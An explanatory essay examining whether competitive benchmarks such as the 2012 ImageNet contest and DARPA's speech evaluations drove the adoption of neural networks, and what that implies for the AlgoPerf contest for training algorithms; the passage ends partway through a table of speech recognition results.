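# Competitive benchmarks and the adoption of deep learning, and whether contests can identify better training algorithms

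## Benchmarks, contests and training algorithms: the background

A competitive benchmark is a shared task with fixed data, rules and scoring, for which rival teams submit their best methods. Since the 1980s researchers have used such contests to compare programs that recognize speech, translate text or label pictures. In 2012 a neural network won the best-known image recognition contest, and computer vision researchers, many of whom had doubted neural networks, soon adopted them. Some researchers now want to use contests to find the best training algorithm, the procedure that fits a network to its data. The question is whether the earlier successes are a good reason to expect these newer contests to work.

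### The argument from precedent

The designers of AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms under the industry consortium MLCommons, make the case directly. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, begin with a complaint about their own field. Researchers have published well over a hundred training methods, nearly every one with a paper reporting large benefits, and most practitioners have never used any of the newer ones. Nobody can say reliably which method is best. Dahl and colleagues then turn to history. Set out as premises, their argument runs as follows:

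1. For years, deep learning researchers published papers to show that neural networks were the better models for classifying images, and the papers did not convince the computer vision community.
2. That community adopted neural networks widely only after the networks had done well in prominent contests.
3. The contests brought about the change, because they supplied evidence that papers could not.
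4. Training algorithms are in a similar position today: many papers, many claims, little agreement and little adoption.
5. It is possible to build a contest that measures training speed under sufficiently realistic conditions.

A contest could show whether the training algorithms in common use are the best available and, if they are not, lead practitioners to adopt better ones.

Dahl and colleagues state most of this explicitly but imply the causal claim in premise 3, since "only after" describes an order of events. Computer vision researchers might have switched because larger datasets and faster processors had recently made neural networks much better, in which case the contest was just where the improvement first showed. One way to check is to compare other fields that held contests, because some changed their methods afterwards and some did not.

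The last step in the argument, that contest results change practice, also needs evidence. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy about how they use benchmark scores. A low score could stop a team from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. Academic researchers mostly accepted public benchmarks as a measure of progress, while people in product and policy work often found them inadequate for substantive decisions. The sample is small, and the interviews were about choosing between finished AI models, so the findings apply to training algorithms only by analogy.

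### Networks, training and optimizers

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. To classify a picture, a computer feeds the brightness of each pixel into the first layer of the formula. This layer multiplies the values by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results go into the next layer, and the last layer produces one score for each possible label.

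The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. Training improves the weights step by step. The computer runs a small batch of examples through the network and measures the error with a loss function, a formula that gives a larger number for worse answers. It then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then starts again with another batch. A long run repeats these steps hundreds of thousands of times.

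The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The simplest in common use is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. For a weight w with gradient g, it computes

new w = w − η × g

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. "Stochastic" refers to the random choice of examples in each batch. The idea is old. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, point out that Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957, a machine that sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes, learned by an instance of the same method.

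SGD has an awkward property. Suppose that one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and another a steady gradient of 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first weight moves by 0.1 at each step and the second by 0.00001. A learning rate small enough for the first may leave the second almost where it started. AdamW, for years the usual default for large language models, deals with this by scaling each weight's step separately. It keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the recent gradients and v for their squares, and computes

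new w = w − η × ( m / (√v + ε) + λ × w )

(This omits a small correction for the first steps.) Dividing by √v cancels most of the difference in scale, so both weights in the example now move by about 0.01 per step. The constant ε prevents division by zero. The term λ × w, called weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero, which tends to keep the network from fitting accidental features of its training examples.

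A person or a search program has to choose η, ε, λ and the two rates at which old gradients fade from the averages. These settings are called hyperparameters, and they are fixed before training rather than learned during it. They matter a great deal in practice, and finding good values takes a lot of computation. Trying five values for each of three hyperparameters, in every combination, takes 125 complete training runs.

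The number of tuning runs affects any comparison with a baseline, the existing method against which researchers measure a new one. If an inventor tunes a new optimizer over 125 runs but runs AdamW once with its standard settings, the new optimizer may win because of the tuning alone. An optimizer is also only one part of a training algorithm, which includes the schedule for changing the learning rate during the run, the measures against overfitting, the order of the data and the rules for tuning.

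### Which model, or which way of training it

In some contests, teams compete to build the model that best solves a task. The organizers fix the data and the scoring method but leave almost everything else to the teams, including the network design, the training procedure, the image processing and the amount of computing. A win is good evidence that the combination of these choices works, but much weaker evidence about any single part, including the training algorithm.

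A contest can instead compare procedures for training a given model. The organizers then also fix the model, and usually a target level of accuracy, so that only the training algorithm varies. The natural score is the time a run needs to reach the target. A referee can quickly test a finished image classifier by running it on pictures, but testing a training algorithm requires training networks from scratch, with whatever tuning the rules allow.

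The line between the model and the training algorithm is not always clear. Batch normalization, for instance, rescales the values inside a network using statistics from the current batch of examples. It is part of the model, but people use it largely because it makes training easier. Dahl and colleagues raise this example and concede that their design assumes a clean separation.

Dahl and colleagues also had to decide how general an answer to look for. A hospital that wants to read scans needs the best model for scans, and a contest on scans will help it. They also consider it legitimate to ask which training algorithm is best for one network on one dataset. But they chose to look for methods that work across many kinds of data and network, because network designs still change so quickly that a narrow answer could soon be out of date. Their contest therefore has to support a broader conclusion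 than an image classification contest does.

### From Bell Labs to DARPA

Sharing data to settle a dispute over methods goes back at least to 1959, when Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers onto punch cards. As Hardt and Recht recount, the Bell Labs researchers then reported that they could not reproduce the results of another researcher, Woody Bledsoe. Bledsoe asked for the cards and used the characters from 40 writers to develop his program and those from the other 10 to test it. His program misread about 60% of the characters. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation later used the same data and the same division, so his error rate of 41.7% could be compared with Bledsoe's. However, fewer than twenty copies of the data may ever have gone out, and the practice did not spread.

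Speech research reached that point later, and under pressure. John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs, chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he published an even harsher letter about speech recognition. According to Liberman's 2010 obituary, *Fred Jelinek*, Pierce mainly objected that the field did not build on its own results. In his view, researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Most American companies and universities then left the field or kept to very limited problems.

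Fred Jelinek, who took over IBM's speech recognition group in 1972, used methods that met the objection. His group treated recognition as the statistical problem of finding the most probable word sequence given the recorded sound. It compared algorithms on the same training and test material, using a score that a computer could calculate.

Results remained hard to compare outside the group. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) describes a government project of the 1970s whose systems had to recognize sentences from an artificial grammar with a perplexity of 2, which means roughly that a recognizer had to choose between two equally likely words at each point. The grammar in IBM's first experiments had a perplexity of about 7, so comparing the two projects' error rates showed little. Jelinek writes that the government project was officially a success because it "met its goals".

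In 1986, Charles Wayne started a new speech recognition program at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. He made the participating groups compete on the same task, with common data and automatic scoring. He brought in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body with no competing system of its own, to prepare the datasets. One of these, TIMIT, appeared as a prototype in December 1988. It contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, already divided into training and test sets.

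Liberman writes that the first purpose of this arrangement was to persuade skeptics that the money would not go to "glamour and deceit". Many researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But he credits the method with lasting benefits. Newcomers could start work without collecting their own data, groups came to share goals and assumptions, and proof of gradual progress kept the funding stable. Over several decades, many small improvements added up to usable speech recognition and translation without any major breakthrough.

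This account comes from a participant's tribute to a colleague, and there was no speech program without evaluations to compare with this one. Money also played a part. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, note that DARPA had the authority and resources to make its method the norm. Wayne first had to convince funders, and the evaluations gave them a record of steady improvement. The argument for AlgoPerf instead needs a contest to make practitioners give up a method they already use.

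### What each part of the framework guards against

Liberman calls Wayne's arrangement the "common task method"; later writers call it the common task framework. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, list its elements as public training data, enrolled competitors and a referee that scores their submissions. The referee holds test data that the competitors have not seen.

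When all teams train on the same public recordings, no team can blame a loss on poorer data or mistake the advantage of better data for a better method.

The hidden test set guards against scores that reflect luck or memory. If contestants have the answers, a program can store them and score 100% without having learned anything. Even without cheating, repeated use of the same test misleads. If 1,000 programs guess at random whether each of 100 pictures shows a cat or a dog, they will get 50 right on average, but the best of them will typically get about 66. On 100 new pictures, that program's expected score is 50 again. A researcher who tries 1,000 variants of a method and publishes the best test score makes the same mistake less obviously. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates this with a well-known cartoon, in which anyone who tests enough colors of jelly bean for a link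 with acne will eventually find one that passes the usual test of statistical significance.

Hiding the answers is not enough if contestants can submit entries without limit. In the cat-and-dog test, a contestant could submit "cat" for every picture, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 101 submissions, the contestant would know every answer. Organizers therefore limit submissions or keep a second test set in reserve. Hardt and Recht describe how the contest company Kaggle ranks entrants on one secret set during a competition and picks the winner on another.

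Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions under which a test score is a sound estimate of how a model will do on new cases. The test data must be independent of the models, the examples must be independent draws from the same source as the new cases, and there must be enough examples. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the typical chance error in the measured score is 3 percentage points with 100 test examples and 0.3 points with 10,000. It is harder to get enough examples in a contest for general-purpose training algorithms. Each example is a new training problem, with its own data and model, and requires at least one full training run, so the organizers can include only a few.

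The neutral scorer guards against bias from people who have a stake in the results they report. An inventor who runs the only comparison can choose the measure of success after seeing the outcome, leave out the tests that went badly, or put little effort into the rival method. Dahl and colleagues see this conflict of interest in research on training algorithms, where the paper that introduces a method is usually also the main evidence for it, and the paper's authors control the baselines. In a contest, the supporters of each method prepare their own entry. That helps with weak baselines only if somebody who cares about the established method enters it and tunes it well.

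Much of machine learning adopted the framework only in part. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began distributing datasets over the internet so that he and others could compare methods on the same problems. His collection became the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which Hardt and Recht credit with helping to spread the practice of separating training data from test data. The repository supplied public data but had no referee, so researchers downloaded the answers with the examples, scored their own methods and published what they chose. By 1995 critics complained that it encouraged dull papers about tiny gains. Raji and colleagues cite a later objection by the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that many researchers had competed to classify the repository's irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

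## How the 2012 ImageNet contest changed computer vision

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which started in 2010, gave researchers public data and scored their entries independently. The UCI repository had provided only the data. A neural network won the 2012 contest with an error rate about ten percentage points below the runner-up's, and within two years nearly every contestant was using neural networks.

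### A million labeled pictures

Fei-Fei Li, then a new professor at Princeton, began the ImageNet dataset in 2007. She took about 22,000 nouns for visible things from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and planned to collect hundreds of pictures for each. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, she and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk instead, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in about two years. The dataset had 15 million pictures in total, according to slides by the ImageNet organizers. PASCAL VOC, the standard contest in the field at the time, had about 30,000, and Li's own earlier dataset had 9,000.

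Many colleagues doubted that existing programs could make use of so many pictures. The main vision conference of 2009 put Li's paper in a poster session, where authors stand beside a printed summary and discuss their work with anyone who stops. Li then turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest to attract interest.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest's design. The organizers picked 1,000 categories, which from 2012 included 120 breeds of dog. They released about 1.2 million labeled pictures for training, 50,000 for contestants' own checks, and 100,000 test pictures without labels (150,000 in the first year). Contestants ran their programs on the test pictures and submitted the answers to a server. The organizers announced the scores only after the contest closed. They collected new pictures for the test so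 that nobody could look up the answers in the published part of ImageNet. They released the 2010 test labels afterwards but kept all later ones secret. They also checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five wrong labels.

Each picture had one label even if it showed several things. A picture with the label "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program could not know which of the two to name. The organizers therefore allowed five guesses per picture and counted the answer as right if any of them matched. For N test pictures,

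top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for picture i matches the label and 1 if it does not. The minimum over the five guesses is 0 as soon as one of them is right. A program that guessed at random would have an error of 99.5%. The organizers also tried two stricter scores. One counted only the first guess, and the other penalized a program more for mistaking a dog for a ship than for confusing two breeds of dog. All three scores put the entries in the same order, so from 2012 they used only the top-5 error.

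### The results from 2010 to 2015

| Year | Winner | Main method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two US universities | hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | neural network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | neural network | 6.7% |
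| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | neural network | 3.57% |

These figures are for entries that used only the contest's own training pictures. In 2012 the Toronto team also submitted an entry trained on both those pictures and the rest of ImageNet. Its error was 15.3%, the figure people usually quote. The University of Tokyo came second with 26.2%, followed by Oxford with 27.0% and Xerox with 27.1%.

Even without the extra data, the Toronto program correctly labeled almost 10,000 more of the 100,000 test pictures than the next best program, from Tokyo. That gap is too large to be due to luck. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly drew 100,000 pictures at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and rescored the entries on each draw. In 99.9% of the draws, Toronto's error rate was between 16.0% and 16.8%, and Tokyo's was between 25.7% and 26.7%.

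The categories changed a little in 2011 and 2012, so comparisons across those years are approximate. The test set stayed the same from 2012 to 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts the error of a trained person at about 5%, which ResNet was the first program to beat. The organizers retired the classification task in 2017, when the winning error was below 2.5%. Researchers later collected new test pictures and found that programs scored lower on them but ranked in much the same order.

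### What AlexNet did differently

Most vision programs before 2012 worked in stages (LeCun, 2013, lecture slides). First, the program used a fixed formula, most commonly SIFT, to describe small patches of the picture, typically by the directions in which the brightness changed. Next, it condensed thousands of these descriptions into one long list of numbers. Only the last stage, a classifier, learned from the labels which lists belonged to which category. The classifier was usually a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. Vision researchers had spent years improving the stages before the classifier, and much of their expertise was in those stages.

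The Toronto team was two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. Their network, later known as AlexNet, learned every stage of its processing from the labeled pictures. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that the team only cropped and resized the pictures and subtracted the average brightness before feeding the raw pixel values into the network.

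AlexNet is a convolutional network. Its early layers apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so a pattern learned in one corner can be recognized anywhere else. The idea was more than twenty years old by 2012. Yann LeCun had used such networks to read handwritten digits, and banks used them to process checks in the 1990s. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights, compared with seven layers and 60,000 weights in a network LeCun described in 1998.

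Most of the new features made it possible to train a network of that size. One was a rule that replaces negative values with zero, used instead of older rules whose output levels off for large inputs. With this change, a small trial network reached a given training error in one-sixth as many passes through the training data. Krizhevsky also wrote fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many small calculations at once and were then used mostly for video games. He split the network across two GPUs because it was too large for the memory of one. A training run took five or six days.

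A network with 60 million weights can memorize 1.2 million pictures instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two main methods to prevent this. They trained on random crops and mirror images, which multiplied the number of training pictures by 2,048, although the copies of any one picture were very similar. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half at every training step, so that units cannot rely on particular other units. The network overfitted substantially when they left out either method.

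Krizhevsky and colleagues used an existing optimizer, SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. They also used weight decay and adjusted the learning rate by hand during training, dividing it by ten whenever the error on the validation images stopped falling. The contest did not limit such tuning, and according to the University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved*, Krizhevsky spent about a year changing settings and retraining before the network beat its competitors.

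The 15.3% error rate also somewhat overstates the network's accuracy, because it comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks. Five networks trained without the extra data gave 16.4%, and a single one gave 18.2%. But the runner-up had also averaged several classifiers, and a single AlexNet would still have beaten it by eight percentage points.

### How the skeptics changed their minds

When a computing journal reprinted the AlexNet paper in 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues added a prologue about the resistance they had met. According to the prologue, the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators around the time of the contest, on the stated ground that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers then believed that people who understood the task had to design such a system carefully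 by hand. Reviewers with that view could reject a paper however accurate its program was. But the prologue is one side's account and gives no scores for LeCun's system, so it does not establish that the reviewers rejected a large improvement.

Other skeptics wanted better evidence. Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at Berkeley, thought in 2010 that people were overselling neural networks. Conference organizers invited him onto panels to argue against neural networks, according to McLellan's report on a talk Malik gave (*Deep Understanding, Not Just Deep Vision*, 2017). Malik also recalls telling Hinton that vision researchers would be convinced only by results on the real-world datasets they used. Neural networks had done well on small pictures of digits and objects, which these researchers regarded as toy problems. If Malik's memory is right, at least one leading skeptic had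 said in advance what would change his mind. Malik likes to think that this conversation helped inspire AlexNet.

Krizhevsky presented the result to a full room at a workshop in Florence in October 2012. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, quote an anonymous vision researcher's account of the scene. According to the researcher, the leading figures of the field looked for objections, and one asked whether the network could cope if the image shifted. LeCun answered from the back of the room. Li asked him whether these models differed fundamentally from those he had invented in the 1980s, and he replied that they were exactly the same. The researcher thought the result had wiped out ten years of refinement. Parts of the account are clearly exaggerated. It gives Krizhevsky's age as about 17 and gets the runners-up's error rates slightly wrong.

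In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) recall a vigorous debate over the contest result at the 2012 ImageNet workshop. They reduce it to the question of how far the gain in classifying whole pictures would carry over to detecting objects in PASCAL VOC.

PASCAL VOC had run yearly contests since 2005 and covered 20 kinds of object, such as cars, cats and chairs. In its detection task, a program has to draw a box around every object and name it. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is large enough, usually half the area the two cover together. Precision is the share of the program's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects it finds. A program can raise its recall by proposing more boxes, but this usually lowers its precision, so the organizers average the precision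 over different levels of recall and then over the 20 kinds. This score, called the mean average precision, had hardly risen between 2010 and 2012.

Girshick and colleagues, including Malik, built their detector partly from existing methods. An established program proposed about 2,000 regions in each picture that might contain an object. A copy of AlexNet turned each region into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a support vector machine for each kind of object classified the lists. PASCAL VOC had far too few pictures to train a large network from scratch, so they first trained the network on ImageNet and then continued with the PASCAL pictures. This second stage added eight points to the detector's score.

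On the 2010 version of the test, the detector reached a mean average precision of 53.7%, or 50.2% without a final step that adjusted the boxes. An earlier system with hand-designed features had reached 35.1%. Both systems used the same proposed regions, so the gap has to come from how they processed them. Girshick and colleagues submitted each of the two main versions to the test server only once, so they could not have picked the best of several scores.

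By that time, researchers elsewhere had started to switch. Russakovsky and colleagues count 21 teams in the first three years of the ImageNet contest combined. In 2013 alone there were 24, and the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. In 2014 there were 36 teams, and almost all of them used these networks. Some of these teams had lost in 2012. The Oxford group came third that year with hand-designed features, then second in 2014, with an error rate of 7.3%, using the networks described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014).

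Detection changed more slowly than classification. ImageNet added a detection task in 2013, and most entrants used convolutional networks. But the University of Amsterdam won with a system that relied mainly on hand-designed color features and used a network only to rescore the results. The main vision conference of 2013 gave its best paper award to a paper on a detection method of the older kind. A detection researcher could still reasonably doubt neural networks in the summer of 2013. Girshick and colleagues published their results that November.

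Contest entries are an imperfect measure of adoption, since contestants have a reason to copy last year's winner. But deep networks also spread beyond the contest. Hinton, in an interview for the University of Edinburgh, described AlexNet as "the way the dam broke". In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the vision community switched to deep networks within a year or two, and that Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and many other companies were using them widely.

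### A contest win that did not convert the field

A neural network had won an image recognition contest before AlexNet. In 2011, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, won a contest to recognize German traffic signs. The organizers supplied more than 50,000 pictures of 43 kinds of sign. Cireşan's convolutional networks, which also ran on GPUs, misread about 0.5% of the test signs, while people misread about 1.2%. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that their way of splitting a network across two processors resembles one of Cireşan's designs.

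A contest win alone was not enough to change the field's methods. The traffic-sign contest had a held-out test set, rival teams and a clear winner that did better than people, but most vision researchers kept using their existing methods. A year later, Toronto's was still the only one of the six ImageNet teams to enter a deep network.

Malik's advice to Hinton suggests why. Traffic signs are flat, rigid and designed to be easy to tell apart, so a skeptic could group the task with reading digits, which everyone already accepted neural networks could do. The contest also took place at a conference on neural networks, where few people needed persuading. The ImageNet organizers were vision researchers with no stake in neural networks, and Li had thought of neural networks as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". Their contest used ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories, and the entrants included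 groups that had spent years on the established methods.

The ImageNet contest started to change the field only when someone entered a much better method. The first two contests had the same rules and the same amount of data, but nobody entered a deep network, and the winning error fell by only 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011. The number of teams dropped from eleven to four, and Li began to wonder whether the project had failed.

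### Data and processors as a rival explanation

Neural networks may have become much better around 2012 for reasons unrelated to contests. Neural networks need many examples, and before ImageNet the standard datasets for recognizing objects contained at most tens of thousands of labeled pictures. Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning* quotes a neural network researcher who concedes that, with a few thousand training pictures, the convolutional networks of the 1980s and 1990s would have done much worse than ordinary vision systems. If so, the skeptics were right about how neural networks would perform on the datasets they had. In the same collection, Hinton attributes the revival to better hardware, more data and "a slight improvement in the techniques". Krizhevsky and colleagues go further in their epilogue, where they call the ImageNet dataset the "essential missing ingredient"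 and do not mention the contest.

This weakens the first premise of Dahl and colleagues' argument, that years of papers had failed to convince the vision community. Many of those papers may have failed because they did not show a large improvement on images that vision researchers cared about. On this view, a paper with AlexNet's results would have succeeded where they had not.

More data and faster chips helped neural networks far more than they helped the alternatives, so they do not explain the 2012 result by themselves. All six teams that year had the same 1.2 million training pictures, and those that used hand-designed features did no better than the 2011 winner. Other teams also had access to GPUs, and the Amsterdam group had trained its 2011 entry, a support vector machine, on one. The networks' greater benefit from data and chips explains why they did better in 2012, but it does not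 show how quickly a skeptical field would have accepted their advantage without a contest.

### What the contest added to the result

The AlexNet paper also reports results from outside the 2012 contest, so the improvement can be judged separately from the contest. On the 2010 ImageNet data, whose test labels were public by then, the network had a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published result. On a larger set of 8.9 million pictures in 10,184 categories, its error was 40.9%, compared with a previous best of 60.9%. The team could have published these improvements of 8.7 and 20 percentage points without entering the 2012 contest.

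The team did most of its experiments on the 2010 data and could see the test labels, so it could have selected its network by the test score, consciously or not. The larger dataset had no standard test set, and the team divided the pictures into training and test sets itself. The 2012 test labels were secret, which removed both grounds for doubt. The average of five networks had an error of 16.4% on the hidden labels, close to the 17.0% on the public 2010 labels, so the public data had not been misleading. The 18.2% for a single network comes from the 2012 validation pictures, whose labels the contestants had, but Krizhevsky and colleagues write that in their experience validation and test errors differed by no more than 0.1 points.

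The contest added less protection against weak baselines than one might expect. Researchers at Xerox, whose methods had won the 2011 contest, produced the 25.7% error rate on the 2010 data, and they had every reason to make it as low as they could. A shared public dataset gives much of the same protection when rival groups publish their best results on it.

The strongest argument that the contest mattered is based on how reviewers and readers behave. If a conference could reject a paper for using neural networks, then without the contest a strong result might have appeared only at conferences that vision researchers did not attend, or a year or more later. The ImageNet server scored every entry the same way, whatever the organizers thought of the method. The result was then presented to the researchers whose methods had lost, at one of their own conferences, and it came from a test they had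 accepted by entering. The traffic-sign contest lacked this last advantage. *Introduction to Computer Vision* makes a broader claim, that a large labeled dataset does not drive progress without a shared competition. The ImageNet case cannot confirm this, because the contest began only a year after the dataset appeared, and nobody can observe how the field would have used the data alone.

The contest did not, however, settle the matter for the people it was supposed to persuade. Malik recalls that in Florence everyone was impressed but many wondered whether the result was fragile and whether other groups could reproduce it. These doubts were answered without another contest. Krizhevsky had released his code, and Girshick and colleagues built their own version of the network, which came within 2.2 points of the original when allowed one guess per picture. They reported their detection results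 in a paper rather than by winning a competition, though they used the PASCAL VOC test server. Speech researchers had also begun to adopt deep networks around 2010 without an event like the one in Florence.

This evidence suggests that the contest sped up a change that was likely to happen anyway, so it is too strong to say that contests "brought about" the change. The contest brought the result to the right audience and removed several excuses for ignoring it, but the size of the improvement was the main reason researchers were persuaded. Without the contest, vision researchers would probably not have ignored a nine-point improvement on a public dataset for long, especially with the code available, though some might have taken a few more years to accept it.

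The size of the winning margin also matters in a contest between training algorithms. A lead of ten percentage points is hard to dispute by arguing about rules or tuning. By 2014, the gap between first and second place in the ImageNet contest was 0.7 points. With 100,000 test images, that gap was still too large to be due to chance, but it was a much weaker reason to abandon a method that worked.

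The 2012 result also could not show which parts of AlexNet made it more accurate. Krizhevsky and colleagues had to test that themselves by changing one feature at a time. One way of rescaling values inside the network lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points, for example, and a change to how it summarized neighboring values lowered it by 0.3. By 2017 Malik thought that newer techniques had made dropout, another part of AlexNet, much less important. The contest also offered no comparison between SGD, AlexNet's training algorithm, and other ways of training a deep network, because no other team in 2012 had trained one.

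## Speech recognition and machine translation: adoption without a famous contest

Speech researchers began switching to neural networks before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in October 2012. By August 2012, Microsoft and Google had both put neural speech recognition into products, and neither was responding to a contest win. This history is evidence against the claim that a skeptical field needs a contest before it will change its methods.

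### One part of the recognizer

A typical speech recognizer of the 2000s cut the sound into short overlapping frames, one every 10 milliseconds, and described each frame with a few dozen numbers. An acoustic model estimated how well each frame matched each of many speech states, such as the beginning of a particular vowel. The rest of the program combined these estimates with the probabilities of different word sequences and searched for the most likely sentence. The standard acoustic model was the Gaussian mixture model, which describes the typical frames of each state with a sum of several bell curves.

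In 2009, skeptics of neural networks for speech recognition could point to an earlier failure. Around 1990, researchers had tried using networks with a single hidden layer (one layer between the input and the output) as acoustic models. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), the gain was too small for them to replace Gaussian mixtures, and neither the computers nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and a lot of data.

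The new networks had up to eight hidden layers and took several frames as input at once, but they replaced only the acoustic model. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, stress that the search program could stay largely unchanged. A company could therefore try a network without rebuilding its recognizer. Researchers could also compare the old and new acoustic models inside otherwise similar systems, which made the source of an improvement easier to identify.

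### A small lead on TIMIT

Hinton's group at the University of Toronto started with TIMIT, the collection of read sentences from DARPA's speech program. The task was to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech. The score is

error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of phones in the correct transcript

and the same formula applied to words gives the word error rate.

*Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, a 2009 workshop paper by Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, reported an error rate of 23.0% on the standard test of 24 speakers, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result it listed. George Dahl, then a doctoral student, later became the first author of the AlgoPerf paper.

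Even this lead of 1.4 points was somewhat inflated, because 23.0% was the lowest test error among several networks. A stricter procedure would have chosen the network by its error on the separate development set of 50 speakers. The network with the lowest development error in the paper's tables had a test error of 23.5%, which cuts the lead to about 0.9 points.

Li Deng of Microsoft Research had helped build one of the best earlier systems. Vanhoucke, a Google speech researcher, says in the slides *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning* (2013) that Deng reviewed the Toronto paper and did not believe any of it. Deng asked for confusion tables, which list how often a program mistakes each sound for each other sound. Deng and colleagues give a milder account, in which the network was only slightly better than the older system, but Microsoft's analysis found that the two made very different errors.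 This suggested that the network could do things the older system could not, so Microsoft decided to study it further. Deng would have had much less reason to continue if he had seen only the overall score, which is all that a contest ranking shows.

*Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (Dahl et al., 2010) lowered the error to 20.5%. Conventional systems were improving too, and the best one that Hinton and colleagues list reached 21.7%. Hinton and colleagues also warn that gains on TIMIT do not always carry over to larger vocabularies and less controlled recordings. TIMIT was useful mainly because it was small and familiar, so a newcomer could try many designs on it and compare them with established methods that their inventors had tuned.

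### A large lead on Switchboard

Dahl took the method to Microsoft Research in Redmond as an intern. With Deng and two other Microsoft researchers, he applied it to voice queries from Bing's mobile search. After training on 24 hours of recordings, the new system got 69.6% of test sentences entirely right, compared with 63.8% for a strong conventional system. Outsiders could not repeat the test because the recordings belonged to Microsoft.

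According to Knies's Microsoft blog post *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, Dong Yu presented these results at the company's Beijing laboratory in October 2010, and Frank Seide, a researcher there, became interested. The two then worked with Gang Li on Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations that had long been a speech recognition benchmark. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reports that the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a third fewer errors, on recordings from a 2003 NIST evaluation.

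Hinton and colleagues give the intermediate results, which show where the improvement came from. A network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 29.4%, worse than the Gaussian mixture and in line with the disappointing results of the 1990s. Also feeding it the neighboring frames lowered the rate to 25.7%. Spreading about the same number of weights over seven hidden layers lowered it to 19.6%, and further refinements brought it to 18.5%.

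The 27.4% came from the Microsoft team's own baseline, which used the same 309 hours of training recordings as the network but did not adapt to individual speakers. A much more elaborate conventional system adapted to speakers, processed each recording several times, and trained on 2,000 hours of data. It reached 18.6%. The network only matched this system, the strongest conventional one in the comparison, on this test, but it used less than a sixth of the data and a single pass. On an older NIST test, the network's error rate was one point lower, at 16.1% compared with 17.1%.

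### Rival companies repeat the result

Two more of Hinton's students took the method to other companies in the summers of 2010 and 2011, Abdel-rahman Mohamed to IBM and Navdeep Jaitly to Google. In November 2012 the Toronto group and the three companies published the joint paper by Hinton and colleagues, which brought together results on five large tasks:

| Task | Company | Hours of training data | Neural network error | Gaussian mixture error |
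|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (2003 test) | Microsoft | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | Microsoft | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% |
| Google Voice Input | Google | 5,870 | 12.3% | 16.0% (with far more data) |
| YouTube | Google | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% |
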